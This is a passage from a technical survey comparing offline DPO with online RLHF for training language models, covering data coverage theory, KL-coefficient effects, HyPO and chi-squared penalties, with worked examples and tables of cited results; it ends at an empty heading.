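Shi and colleagues construct an example with two-token responses, d features and a first-token reward that depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has error of order k log(d)/n, while DPO has error of order d/n. They cite a study in which a useful reward model relied on 4.2% to 7.5% of the available features. At those percentages, with d = 4,096 and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many labels as the reward model to reach the same error.

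The proof applies more narrowly than these rates suggest. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when n is at least of order d², which in this example is about 17 million comparisons, or about 275 times as many as Ivison and colleagues used from UltraFeedback. The faster rate for rewards also requires a search over small sets of features, which is generally impractical. The paper's bound for a practical estimator is of order √(k log(d)/n), which is worse than DPO's d/n once n reaches d². The theorem shows that an advantage can exist, but it does not explain the size of the advantage in ordinary training.

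The accompanying experiment gives more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues trained DPO and a separate reward model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, using one set of labels for overall quality and another for safety. The separate reward model predicted preferences better, especially with few comparisons. They also cite later experiments by Razin and colleagues on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO again learned the reward less well.

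Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that a policy can gain much of this advantage offline by learning from a separate preference model's probabilities. Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs also used labels from such a model and still fell behind, but those labels showed only which response the model preferred, not the probability it assigned to that preference.

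## Whether data coverage explains the gap

In May 2024, Tang and colleagues found that training on shuffled online data did not close the gap. A month later, Song and colleagues argued that coverage explains why online training performs better. They proved that DPO needs much better coverage than classical RLHF to guarantee a good policy. Both can be right, because theorists use "coverage" for several quantities, and shuffling the data kept only some of them equal between online and offline training.

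### Three versions of coverage

Two of the versions start from the density ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), which is how many times more likely a policy is to produce a response than the reference policy is. Song and colleagues assume that the training responses come from the reference policy. A response with a ratio of 100 is then 100 times rarer in the data than in the policy's own output, so an error on it barely affects the training loss.

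Global coverage holds with constant C if no policy has a density ratio to the reference policy above C on any response. One such policy always gives the reference policy's rarest response, so the smallest valid C is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of that response. Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference. The uncertainty norm in Xiong and colleagues' bounds uses only the feature differences in the compared pairs, not density ratios.

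The three-response example shows how these versions differ. B's reward is halfway between A's and C's. Two shared features can express this if A has the features (1, 0), B has (½, ½) and C has (0, 1). The table below varies how often the reference policy gives C, and assumes 1,000 pairs with both responses drawn from that policy. The norms are for the difference between C and A and leave out λ.

| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Global constant | Local constant within 0.1 nats | Norm, shared features | Norm, one feature per response |
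|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| 0.60, 0.3999, 0.0001 | 10,000 | 226 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | infinite | 1.7 | 0.095 | infinite |

When C is removed from the data, the global constant becomes infinite but the local one falls to 1.7. Any policy that ever gives C then has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, so local coverage excludes that policy. A response that is very rare but still present makes both constants large.

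When the responses share features, the norm hardly changes, because comparing B with A reveals half of the difference between C and A. If each response has its own feature, those comparisons reveal nothing about C. So the same dataset can have very poor coverage by one measure and adequate coverage by another.

### How DPO can fail without global coverage

Song and colleagues prove their negative result with three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. The last row of the table is such a case. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 54.8% of the time and B 45.2% of the time, and never gives C.

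Suppose DPO ends with a policy whose implied rewards for A and B, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt, are both too low by 0.05. Because this small error is the same for both responses, the policy still predicts every comparison between A and B perfectly, and the DPO loss is as low as it can be.

Lowering an implied reward by 0.05 multiplies the response's probability by e^(−0.05), or 0.951. The policy therefore gives A 52.1% of the time and B 43.0%. The remaining 4.9% goes to C, which has zero probability under the reference. This adds 0.049 · log(0.049/0) to the KL divergence, making the divergence infinite and the regularized objective minus infinity.

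At β = 0.1, the same error of 0.05 puts 39% of the probability on C. The loss doesn't penalize this, because C appears in no pair. Xu and colleagues had already constructed a failure of this kind, but theirs required arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, while here the reward is almost exactly right on every response in the data. Song and colleagues prove the same result for IPO, the loss that Tang and colleagues used.

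Classical RLHF avoids the failure if its reward model's outputs are bounded, say between −R′ and R′. Its exact solution is π₀ · exp(r̂/β)/Z, which gives C no probability if the reference policy π₀ gives it none. The KL divergence of this solution from π₀ is its average reward divided by β, minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the average reward of π₀ divided by β. The KL divergence is therefore at most the difference between the two policies' average rewards, divided by β, which can't exceed 2R′/β.

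Training controls the average squared reward error ε on the reference policy's responses, but the suboptimality gap depends on errors on the responses of the best policy and the learned policy. The density ratios between these two policies and the reference policy are used to bound the second kind of error in terms of the first. The resulting bound on the gap is of order C·√ε for both methods, where C is the global coverage constant for DPO and the local coverage constant for a KL divergence of 2R′/β for RLHF.

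### How large is the difference in practice?

The KL divergence in the counterexample is infinite only because a probability is exactly zero, which a language model's output layer never produces. If the reference policy gave C a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a share of 4.9% would add about 2.1 nats to the divergence, which is significant but finite.

Local coverage also becomes less of an advantage as β falls. In the second row of the table, with R′ = 1 and β = 1, Song and colleagues' theorem for RLHF uses the local constant for policies within a radius of 2 nats. That constant is about 2,800, compared with a global constant of 10,000. At β = 0.1, the radius is 20 nats and includes every policy in the example, so the two constants are equal. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large density ratios.

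The data can cover RLHF's policy better than the local coverage constant indicates. If the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, the density ratios of RLHF's policy to the reference policy are at most e^(1/β), the same bound that holds for π⋆. DPO's policy has no such bound, because its implied rewards can take any value.

Song and colleagues conjectured that RLHF cannot succeed when the data cover only the best policy, but Wu and colleagues later gave a guarantee for that case, with a factor exponential in 1/β.

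A result from 2025 seems to contradict the claim that offline training needs global coverage. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a guarantee for DPO, IPO and related losses that requires coverage of the best policy only. Their condition is that the squared reward error on the best policy's responses is at most C times the error on the training responses, for every reward the policy class can express. Under this condition and some others,

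KL(π⋆ ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + e^R · Cε/(2c),

where ε is now the excess training loss, c is the curvature of the loss near its minimum and R bounds the differences in log-ratios.

Both results hold because they concern different quantities. The suboptimality gap is β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), which is infinite in the counterexample. Agarwal and colleagues bound the divergence in the other direction, KL(π⋆ ‖ π), which averages over the best policy's responses. In the counterexample at β = 1, this divergence is only 0.05 nats, because the best policy never gives C and the average therefore excludes it. They also assume bounded log-probabilities, which rules out a reference probability of zero, but their bound then includes the factor e^R.

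Their experiment suggests how serious that drawback can be. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using either DPO's logistic loss or a squared loss like IPO's. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then compared the summaries with the initial policy's. The model trained with DPO improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The one trained with the squared loss peaked at a similar time and stayed stable.

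At the end of training, the average difference in log-ratios was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. Substituting these averages for R gives e^R of about 6 × 10³¹ for DPO and 108 for the squared loss. The curvature on the scaled log-ratios was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss.

Agarwal and colleagues trained with both losses on the same offline data, so poor data coverage alone cannot explain why only one of them collapsed. They did not vary the dataset or include an online arm, so their experiment supports the role of the loss in the bound but does not test the role of C.

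### Responses that the data leave out

The counterexample proves that DPO's loss permits a bad policy, but not that training will produce one. Training starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the data compare only A with B, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each response. Every DPO update then raises B's score, lowers A's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged.

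At β = 0.1, training on unlimited labels converges to a policy that gives A 1% of the time, B 96% and C 3%. C stays rare, whereas in the counterexample it could take over. But the best policy gives C 98% of the time, and nothing in the data pushes the model towards that policy.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an unseen response unchanged. In this example, C's score stays the same, but its probability rises to 10.5% early in training and then falls to 2.6% as the other scores change. The theorem's practical point still holds, because training does not directly raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data.

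A real network uses the same parameters to score all responses, so training on some responses changes the scores of others. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. DPO and an online method with a learned reward both made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. The falling probabilities that Tang and colleagues observed may therefore be harmless, because the lost probability can go to better responses.

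It can also go to worse ones. Song and colleagues repeated the test with 500 unrelated responses, half of them missing from the data, and DPO raised the average probability of the missing half, whose rewards were random. (Their worked example of successful extrapolation assigns the unseen response the lowest reward, probably because the reward weights are in the wrong order. Reversing them makes the argument work.)

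### Adding KL control without new labels

If DPO's main problem is uncontrolled drift, penalizing the KL divergence measured on the policy's own responses should help. Song and colleagues' method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds only this penalty to DPO. It trains on offline pairs with the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence, which it estimates from two responses per prompt sampled from the current policy. These responses require neither labels nor a reward model.

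The HyPO experiments used Reddit summaries and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both methods trained for one pass over 92,900 human preference pairs with β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries, and a reward model trained on the same preference data provided a second score. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Model and method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
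|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 0.16 (0.05) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 0.37 (0.05) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 2.43 (0.10) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 2.51 (0.13) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO's policy wins more often and stays closer to the reference policy at both model sizes. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, where it is several times the standard error. Most of the improvement in the regularized objective comes from the KL term. For the smaller model at β = 0.05, the 18-nat reduction in KL adds 0.89 to the objective, while the higher reward-model score adds 0.21.

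The penalty was light, since with λ = 0.0001 a KL divergence of 45 nats adds 0.0045 to a loss that starts at 0.69. The HyPO policies still moved far from the reference policy. These summaries are at most 53 tokens long, so 27 nats is at least half a nat per token. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data, HyPO drifted less than DPO throughout.

Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the initial model scored 26.0, DPO 28.4 and HyPO 30.7. On MT-Bench, HyPO roughly matched the initial model (8.09 against 8.10), while DPO fell to 7.75. These results are weaker evidence about KL control because HyPO also had a length penalty that DPO lacked. They report no KL divergences for these policies. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with three for DPO.

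The summarization results are good evidence that uncontrolled drift hurts offline DPO, but weaker evidence that poor coverage causes the drift, because Song and colleagues neither measured coverage nor changed the dataset. A higher β, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping might also have reduced the KL divergence and improved the win rate. Comparing reward–KL frontiers would settle whether they would have, but the table has only one point per method.

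KL control does not explain the whole online advantage either. Song and colleagues note that HyPO still wins less often than PPO on this task and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. Swamy and colleagues later found evidence for that explanation on the same task.

### Moving the best responses away from the reference

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (April 2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, directly varied where the best responses lie. In their clearest experiments, the true reward depended only on the length of the language model's response, so they knew it exactly. They still trained the policy with PPO on a reward model learned from offline comparisons and added no new labels.

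They constructed three cases:

| Case | Best responses | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | near the average length of 203, which the reference often gives | overlap well with the reference | almost none |
| Min Length | as short as possible, which the reference rarely gives | overlap well with the reference | faster and better training |
| Skew Length | as short as possible | mostly much shorter than the reference's responses | faster and better training, with larger gaps in proxy reward |

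To vary how on-policy the training was, they sampled batches of 64 to 256 responses from the current policy and trained on 64 responses per update. With the larger batches, the policy had already changed by the time it trained on the later responses.

The contrast between Mode Length and Min Length matches the theory, which predicts that on-policy sampling matters when the best policy is far from the reference but hardly matters when it is near. Offline DPO also fit this pattern, doing about as well as on-policy DPO in Mode Length and worse in the other two cases.

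Coverage explains the Skew Length results less well. The preference data in Skew Length contain many short responses, so they cover the best policy better than the data in Min Length do. If on-policy sampling helped mainly by making up for missing data, it should have mattered less in Skew Length. But Tajwar and colleagues found larger differences in proxy reward at any given step there than in Min Length. This suggests that a best policy far from the starting policy is hard to reach even when the data cover it. However, these are differences in training speed under a fixed proxy reward, and the experiments compared fresh samples with slightly stale ones.

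Tajwar and colleagues then trained Pythia-1.4B on instructions from AlpacaFarm, using a gold reward model to label pairs of the reference policy's responses. Fresher samples again led to higher gold reward, with two training algorithms. They cite evidence that preference labels favour responses much longer than people usually write, so the best responses in ordinary chat training would also differ from those the reference policy usually produces.

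### Changing where the training pairs come from

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared the two sources of data by labelling both with PairRM, a small preference model. They relabelled UltraFeedback's existing responses and labelled new responses from each policy. They then trained each policy with DPO for two rounds, using either source in each round. The table gives the change in length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, in percentage points.

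| Policy and previous training | Next round on offline pairs | Next round on on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after offline pairs | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after on-policy pairs | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, none | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after offline pairs | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after on-policy pairs | +8.5 | about +5.4 |
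| Phi-2 (2.7B), none | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), after offline pairs | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), after on-policy pairs | +1.5 | +1.3 |

On-policy data are far better for Llama-3 in every comparison. For Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, offline data work better at first. After one round of training on offline data, on-policy data become four times as effective. Phi-2 gains little from either source.

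Sun and colleagues explain the reversal by dividing training into a stage that benefits from diverse data and a later one that benefits from high-quality data. Coverage offers a similar but simpler explanation. The fine-tuned Zephyr model scored only 8.1 on the benchmark, so two of its own responses seldom included a very good one, while UltraFeedback contained responses from stronger models. Llama-3 already scored 24.6, and its own responses were probably closer to those of its best policy than UltraFeedback's were. On this explanation, training works better with whichever data source is closer to the best policy, which is not always on-policy sampling.

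This is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' argument about alignment with the best policy, because a weak policy may still be far from it.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the quality of preferred responses from that of rejected ones. The experiments trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The fine-tuned model scored 12.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

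The data need to contain good responses, but which bad ones they contain matters much less. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response in steps from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred response was always the best one, rejecting the second-best response instead of the worst lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. Widening the quality gap within each pair while keeping the preferred responses the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

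The paper also tests an online method that keeps the best response as the preferred one and generates new rejected responses from the current policy. This method scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback, about one point more than training on the offline pairs, and 19.0 on a smaller dataset, about two points less. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone scored 35.8 and 18.7. On-policy sampling evidently helps little if it never provides a better response to prefer.

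One result goes against the second prediction, that online data help most where offline coverage is poor. Mixing in 10% of responses sampled from the model before training raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the offline preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. If good preferred responses mean better coverage of the best policy, the gain should have been larger when they were poor. But responses from an untrained policy can't supply the missing excellent answers, so this tests on-policy data in general, not the improving policies in the theorems. The mixture with good responses also lowered the score on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7.

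### Why matched data might still fail

Coverage is hard to dismiss as an explanation, because moving the best responses or changing the source of the pairs can erase or even reverse the online advantage in these experiments. Yet on most tasks, Tang and colleagues' offline learner gained little from training on the pairs generated by an online run.

Measured by density ratio, their shuffled data covered the final online policy well. If a tenth of the pairs came from policies close to that policy, its density ratio relative to the shuffled dataset is at most about 10. If we treat the final online policy as the best one, Agarwal and colleagues' condition on coverage of the best policy would then hold with a modest constant. So a shortage of good responses in the data is a poor explanation for the failure.

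Coverage could still explain the gap if the shuffled dataset lacked global coverage. The dataset contained the online learner's responses, but an offline learner trained on them takes a different path and may shift probability to responses that neither policy had produced before. The IPO loss doesn't measure that shift. When an online learner makes the same mistake, it soon samples the bad response and the proxy gives it a low rating. Each learner therefore needs data on its own mistakes, which another learner's data may not include. The successful replay in the original order is consistent with this, because both learners made the same mistakes.

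Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, which weakens this reply. If the harm from drift depended only on distance, the offline policies should have done as well as the online ones. Defending the reply requires claiming that the offline policies moved the same distance in worse directions. That is plausible, but nobody measured it in that experiment.

Skew Length and Tang and colleagues' failed attempt to train on pairs from the final online policy are evidence for an optimization explanation. In both cases, the data contained the good responses but was far from the starting policy. Zephyr is harder to explain this way, because it learned more from other models' responses than from its own.

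Tajwar and colleagues offer a possible reason. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned in the same way as Zephyr, on UltraFeedback, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both became less likely. They attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's pairs, which often contrast a strong model's response with a weaker model's, so the network can raise the probability of one without raising that of the other. Distant data may therefore be usable when the two responses differ clearly. Pairs from a single late policy, such as Tang and colleagues', would differ much less.

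Adding HyPO's penalty to a run on shuffled data would help decide between the two explanations. The penalty acts on the policy's own samples, so it should recover much of the online advantage if the offline learner fails because it drifts to responses outside the data. If the learner fails because early updates on distant responses are wasted, the penalty should change little. Neither Song and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues ran this test.

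### Measuring coverage in a language model

Song et al., Tajwar et al., Agarwal et al. and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* do not estimate a coverage constant for the language models they train, though Agarwal et al. do estimate the other two constants in their bound. Sun et al. propose a procedure for judging whether the offline data or the current policy better approximates the distribution of text implied by the preference labels. This helps in choosing between the two sources of data, but it does not give a constant that could be used in a theorem.

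The published KL divergences imply lower limits on the coverage constants, because the KL divergence is the average log-ratio and the largest log-ratio can't be smaller than the average. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the 1.4B DPO policy was 44.9 nats from the reference, so its largest density ratio and the global constant are both at least e^44.9, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. The HyPO policy was 27.1 nats from the reference, so its largest density ratio and the local constant for that distance are both at least e^27.1, or about 6 × 10¹¹.

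Either number makes the bounds useless as numerical predictions. Ignoring other constants, a bound of C·√ε is below 1 only if ε, the mean squared reward error, is below about 10⁻³⁹ with the first value or 3 × 10⁻²⁴ with the second. Song and colleagues' theorems can explain why DPO might drift and why a KL penalty on the policy's own samples might stop it, but not why HyPO's advantage was four points in one model and six in the other.

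The uncertainty norm is more practical to measure. If the features come from the last layer of a trained reward model and there are 4,096 of them, the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries, which is small by the standards of language models. An experimenter could compute the norm along the direction from the reference policy to a well-trained one, for the offline data and for the online data, and check whether their ratio predicts the gain from online training. The calculation assumes that the features are fixed and the reward is linear in them, so a failed prediction could mean that those assumptions were wrong.

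## How results depend on the KL coefficient

The third prediction is that offline training gets harder as the KL coefficient β falls, so the advantage of online training should grow. Theory published since Xiong and colleagues' paper makes both claims more precise and limits the second. Hardly any experiments have tested them, because most use a single value of β.

### From reward errors to the suboptimality gap

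The leading term in Xiong and colleagues' bounds doesn't contain β. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved a bound of a different form:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E(r̂ − r⋆)².

The average is taken over responses from a policy between the learned policy π̂ and the best policy π⋆. The KL penalty gives the objective a rounded peak, so a policy near the peak has a loss proportional to its squared distance from the peak. A reward error shifts the policy in proportion to the error divided by β, and the loss is proportional to β times the square of that shift, so it scales as the squared error divided by β.

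If the typical reward error is 0.05, then ignoring constants, the squared form gives a gap of 0.0025 at β = 1, 0.025 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 0.01. The older form gives 0.05 at every β, so it is tighter when β is below 0.05.

The older proofs drop the KL term from the exact expression for the gap, then separately bound how much the estimate undervalues the best policy's responses and how much it overvalues the learned policy's. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, suppose the estimate puts B's reward 0.1 too high and β = 1. The two terms are then −0.0362 and 0.0385. They nearly cancel because the two policies choose each response with almost the same probability, and the KL term halves what remains. The true gap is 0.0012, while adding the sizes of the two terms gives 0.075.

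The squared form is still a worst-case bound. If β falls to 0.1 in this example, the bound allows the gap to grow tenfold, but it grows only from 0.0012 to 0.0019. If the error is on A instead, the gap shrinks from 0.0012 to 0.00003, because at β = 0.1 the best policy almost never gives A. A smaller β does the most harm when the reward errors are on responses that compete with the best one.

Online training can't avoid the dependence on β altogether. Zhao and colleagues also proved that, on some problems, every algorithm needs on the order of min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) labels to reach a gap of ε. The theorem holds for β below 0.25 and ε below about 0.004. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, 1/(βε) is 5,000 and 1/ε² is 250,000, so the first sets the bound, and halving β doubles it.

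### How far the best policy can move

With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy, π⋆, can make a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. This follows from the formula for π⋆, because the weights e^(r⋆/β) and their average, Z, all lie between 1 and e^(1/β). Wu and colleagues also state that no response becomes less likely by more than the same factor.

The ratio comes close to the upper limit only if good responses are rare and the rest have rewards near 0. The table gives the exact ratio when good responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0.

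| Reference probability of good responses | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 7.3 | 957 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 21,600 | 998,000 |
| Upper limit, e^(1/β) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 490 million |

The probability in the first column can be the combined probability of many good responses, since the formula multiplies each one's probability by the same factor. If the reference policy already gives a good answer one time in ten, the ratio is at most 10, however small β is. If it gives one only one time in a million, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the ratio 46-fold. The effect of β on coverage should therefore be much larger on tasks where the reference policy rarely succeeds.

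### Why coverage matters more offline

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain how this ratio enters the offline error. They analyse a learner that subtracts the uncertainty from each reward estimate. Responses whose rewards it underestimates become less likely, so the average squared error is largest under the best policy. The bound therefore depends on reward errors for the best policy's responses, which may be scarce in the offline data.

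The online algorithm in *Logarithmic Regret* adds the uncertainty to its reward estimate instead. Responses whose rewards it overestimates become more likely, and the average squared error is largest under the current policy. Zhao and colleagues can then bound the gap by errors on the responses the learner is about to sample. If those errors are large, the next labels reduce them, and the bound needs no assumption about the reference policy's coverage.

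Two papers work out the consequences for a simple problem with a finite list of responses and numerical rewards. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) covers offline learning, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers online learning. Let C be the largest density ratio of the best policy to the reference policy. For one prompt with K possible responses and n observed rewards, the rates are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

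| | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Offline gap | KC/(βn), if β is above √(KC/n) | √(KC/n) |
| Average online gap | K/(βn), if β is above √(K/n) | √(K/n) |

Both papers prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. The offline lower bound and the online upper bound together imply that, on some problems, every offline method does worse than a known online method, provided C is large enough to outweigh these factors.

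The rates also predict how the advantage changes with β. Take K = 10 responses, n = 1,000,000 observations and a reference policy that gives a good response 0.1% of the time:

| β | C | Offline gap | Average online gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 957 | 0.096 | 0.0001 | 957 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |
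| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 32 |

The relative advantage of online learning grows until β reaches about 0.1 and then shrinks. By then the offline gap has levelled off near its ceiling, while the online gap keeps rising. The third prediction therefore holds only over a range of β, at least when we measure the advantage as a ratio. The absolute difference stays close to 0.1 after its initial rise.

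The missing logarithms matter as well. The online bound has a factor of log² n, which is about 190 for a million observations, and that would wipe out the advantage at β = 1 and β = 0.5. (The offline bound hides logarithms of its own.)

No one has shown that the full factor of 22,000 at β = 0.1 is unavoidable in offline training. The offline lower bound in Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper covers values of C only up to e^(1/(4β)), which is 12 at that β. Wu and colleagues' online guarantee includes a factor of e^(1/β), but Ji and colleagues' online rate does not. Ji and colleagues' algorithm observes rewards and explores deliberately, so the exponential factor is not unavoidable for online learning in general.

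Similar rates hold for preference labels. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) prove an offline gap proportional to 1/(βn), where β is the KL coefficient (the paper uses β for its inverse). Their result is for Bradley–Terry labels, some of which the labeller flips at random to protect privacy. Flipping 10% of labels reduces the effective sample size to 64% of n for any β, so random labelling noise should not change how the result depends on β in this range.

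### A bound that points the other way

The two-stage algorithm in *Sharp Analysis* leads to a different prediction. The learner first labels responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes an intermediate policy. It then labels responses from that policy and refits the reward to both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by D², the largest possible ratio of the squared reward error on any one response to the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. The algorithm needs about D²/β² labels in the first stage and 1/(βε) in the second.

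The first stage has to bring the reward error below about β on every response. The density ratio between the final and intermediate policies is then at most e⁴ (about 55), so poor coverage no longer multiplies the number of labels needed in the second stage. An offline learner needs about D²/(βε) labels, because poor coverage increases the number it needs at every level of accuracy.

With D² = 100 and a target gap of 0.001, offline training needs 91 times as much data as the two-stage online method at β = 1, 50 times as much at β = 0.1, and 9 times as much at β = 0.01. The online advantage shrinks here as β falls because the first stage, which uses only the reference policy's responses, comes to require most of the two-stage method's data.

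The two predictions differ because they use different measures of coverage. D² covers every response and doesn't change when the best policy moves. With this measure, the reference policy's data are already informative about every response, and a lower β only requires more accuracy. The density ratio C grows as β falls, because the best policy moves into regions with few data. An experiment that varied β without measuring coverage could find either pattern and still fit one of the bounds.

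### Who has varied β

The main online and offline comparisons with language models provide little evidence about how results depend on the KL coefficient, β. Xiong et al., Guo et al. and Dong et al. all used β = 0.1, and Song et al. used 0.05 in their summarization experiment. We can't estimate the effect of β by comparing results across these papers, because their models, labels and tasks also differ.

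Tang and colleagues tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 offline but kept it at 0.1 online, so their results don't show whether the online advantage depends on β.

No published experiment appears to vary β in both an online and an offline arm with equal numbers of labels. The closest is Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 experiment with GPT-2-large, which used DPO with β from 0.05 to 5 and PPO with target KL divergences from 3 to 12 nats. Offline DPO outperformed PPO across these ranges, but it did so even when PPO used the true reward, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of label information.

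In a 2024 follow-up, Rafailov and other colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC. Summary quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference, often within the first pass through the data. The study had no online arm that collected new labels, but it suggests that training length is as much a part of regularization as β.

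The theory papers contain small synthetic tests. In *Sharp Analysis*, Zhao and colleagues generated prompts as random ten-dimensional vectors, gave each prompt five possible responses and simulated preference labels. The gap was much smaller when they drew half the samples from the reference policy and half from an intermediate policy than when they drew them all from the reference policy. In a separate test, changing the KL coefficient also greatly affected the gap. They ran ten trials for each setting.

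The reference policy in these tests chooses uniformly among the five responses, so no density ratio exceeds 5, even at very small β. The benefit of mixed sampling therefore didn't come from finding responses that the reference policy almost never gives. The two tests also don't show whether that benefit grows as β falls. Combining them would only require running both sampling schemes at each value of β.

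Zhao and colleagues' 2025 simulations vary coverage instead. With two possible responses, the gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, as the squared-error bound predicts. In a larger linear problem, reference policies with worse coverage consistently had larger gaps.

The effect was weaker on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the learner chooses a label for each image. One reference policy chose uniformly among the labels, and the other put half its probability on a single label and spread the rest evenly. The second policy led to larger gaps in small samples, but the difference faded as the sample grew. If the coverage constant multiplied the gap at every sample size, the difference would persist on a logarithmic scale. The fading is consistent with a worst-case bound, but the MNIST result is weaker evidence for the multiplicative form than the simulations are.

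### Replacing the KL penalty

The density ratio π/π₀ can grow exponentially because the KL penalty rises only with the logarithm of the ratio. A chi-squared penalty rises with the square of the ratio, which keeps the ratio much smaller. If the penalty is β times half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response at most 1 + 1/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, that limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty.

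For chi-squared and similar penalties, Zhao and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the number of samples needed is still of order 1/(βε), but without a coverage constant. The proof averages the squared reward error over the reference policy's responses, which are the responses in the dataset. Their simulations agree with the result. In the linear problem, the gaps under different reference policies became nearly equal at large sample sizes, and on MNIST the difference between policies disappeared quickly.

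The improvement comes partly from setting an easier goal. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives C 98% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.99. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty gives C 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and A never, and its expected reward is 0.81. Each penalty's suboptimality gap measures the distance to a different optimum, so a smaller gap under one penalty doesn't imply a better policy than a larger gap under the other.

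Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimization (2024) applies this idea to DPO. It combines the two penalties by adding the density ratio to its logarithm in the DPO loss. At β = 0.1, making a response 1,000 times as likely raises its implied reward by 0.69 in DPO and by about 100 in the new loss. The new loss can therefore fit the labels with much smaller changes in probability. In their experiments on Reddit summaries, the method held up better than DPO when β was small or training was long.

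The change has much less effect when a response becomes less likely. Making a response 1,000 times less likely lowers its implied reward by 0.69 in DPO and 0.79 in the new loss. The chi-squared term therefore does little to stop both responses in a pair from becoming less likely, as they often did in Tang and colleagues' offline runs.

Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty in both online and offline training could test whether coverage causes the online advantage. If it does, the advantage should shrink. If the advantage comes from easier optimization or a separate reward model, changing the penalty should affect it less.

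### Why β doesn't measure distance

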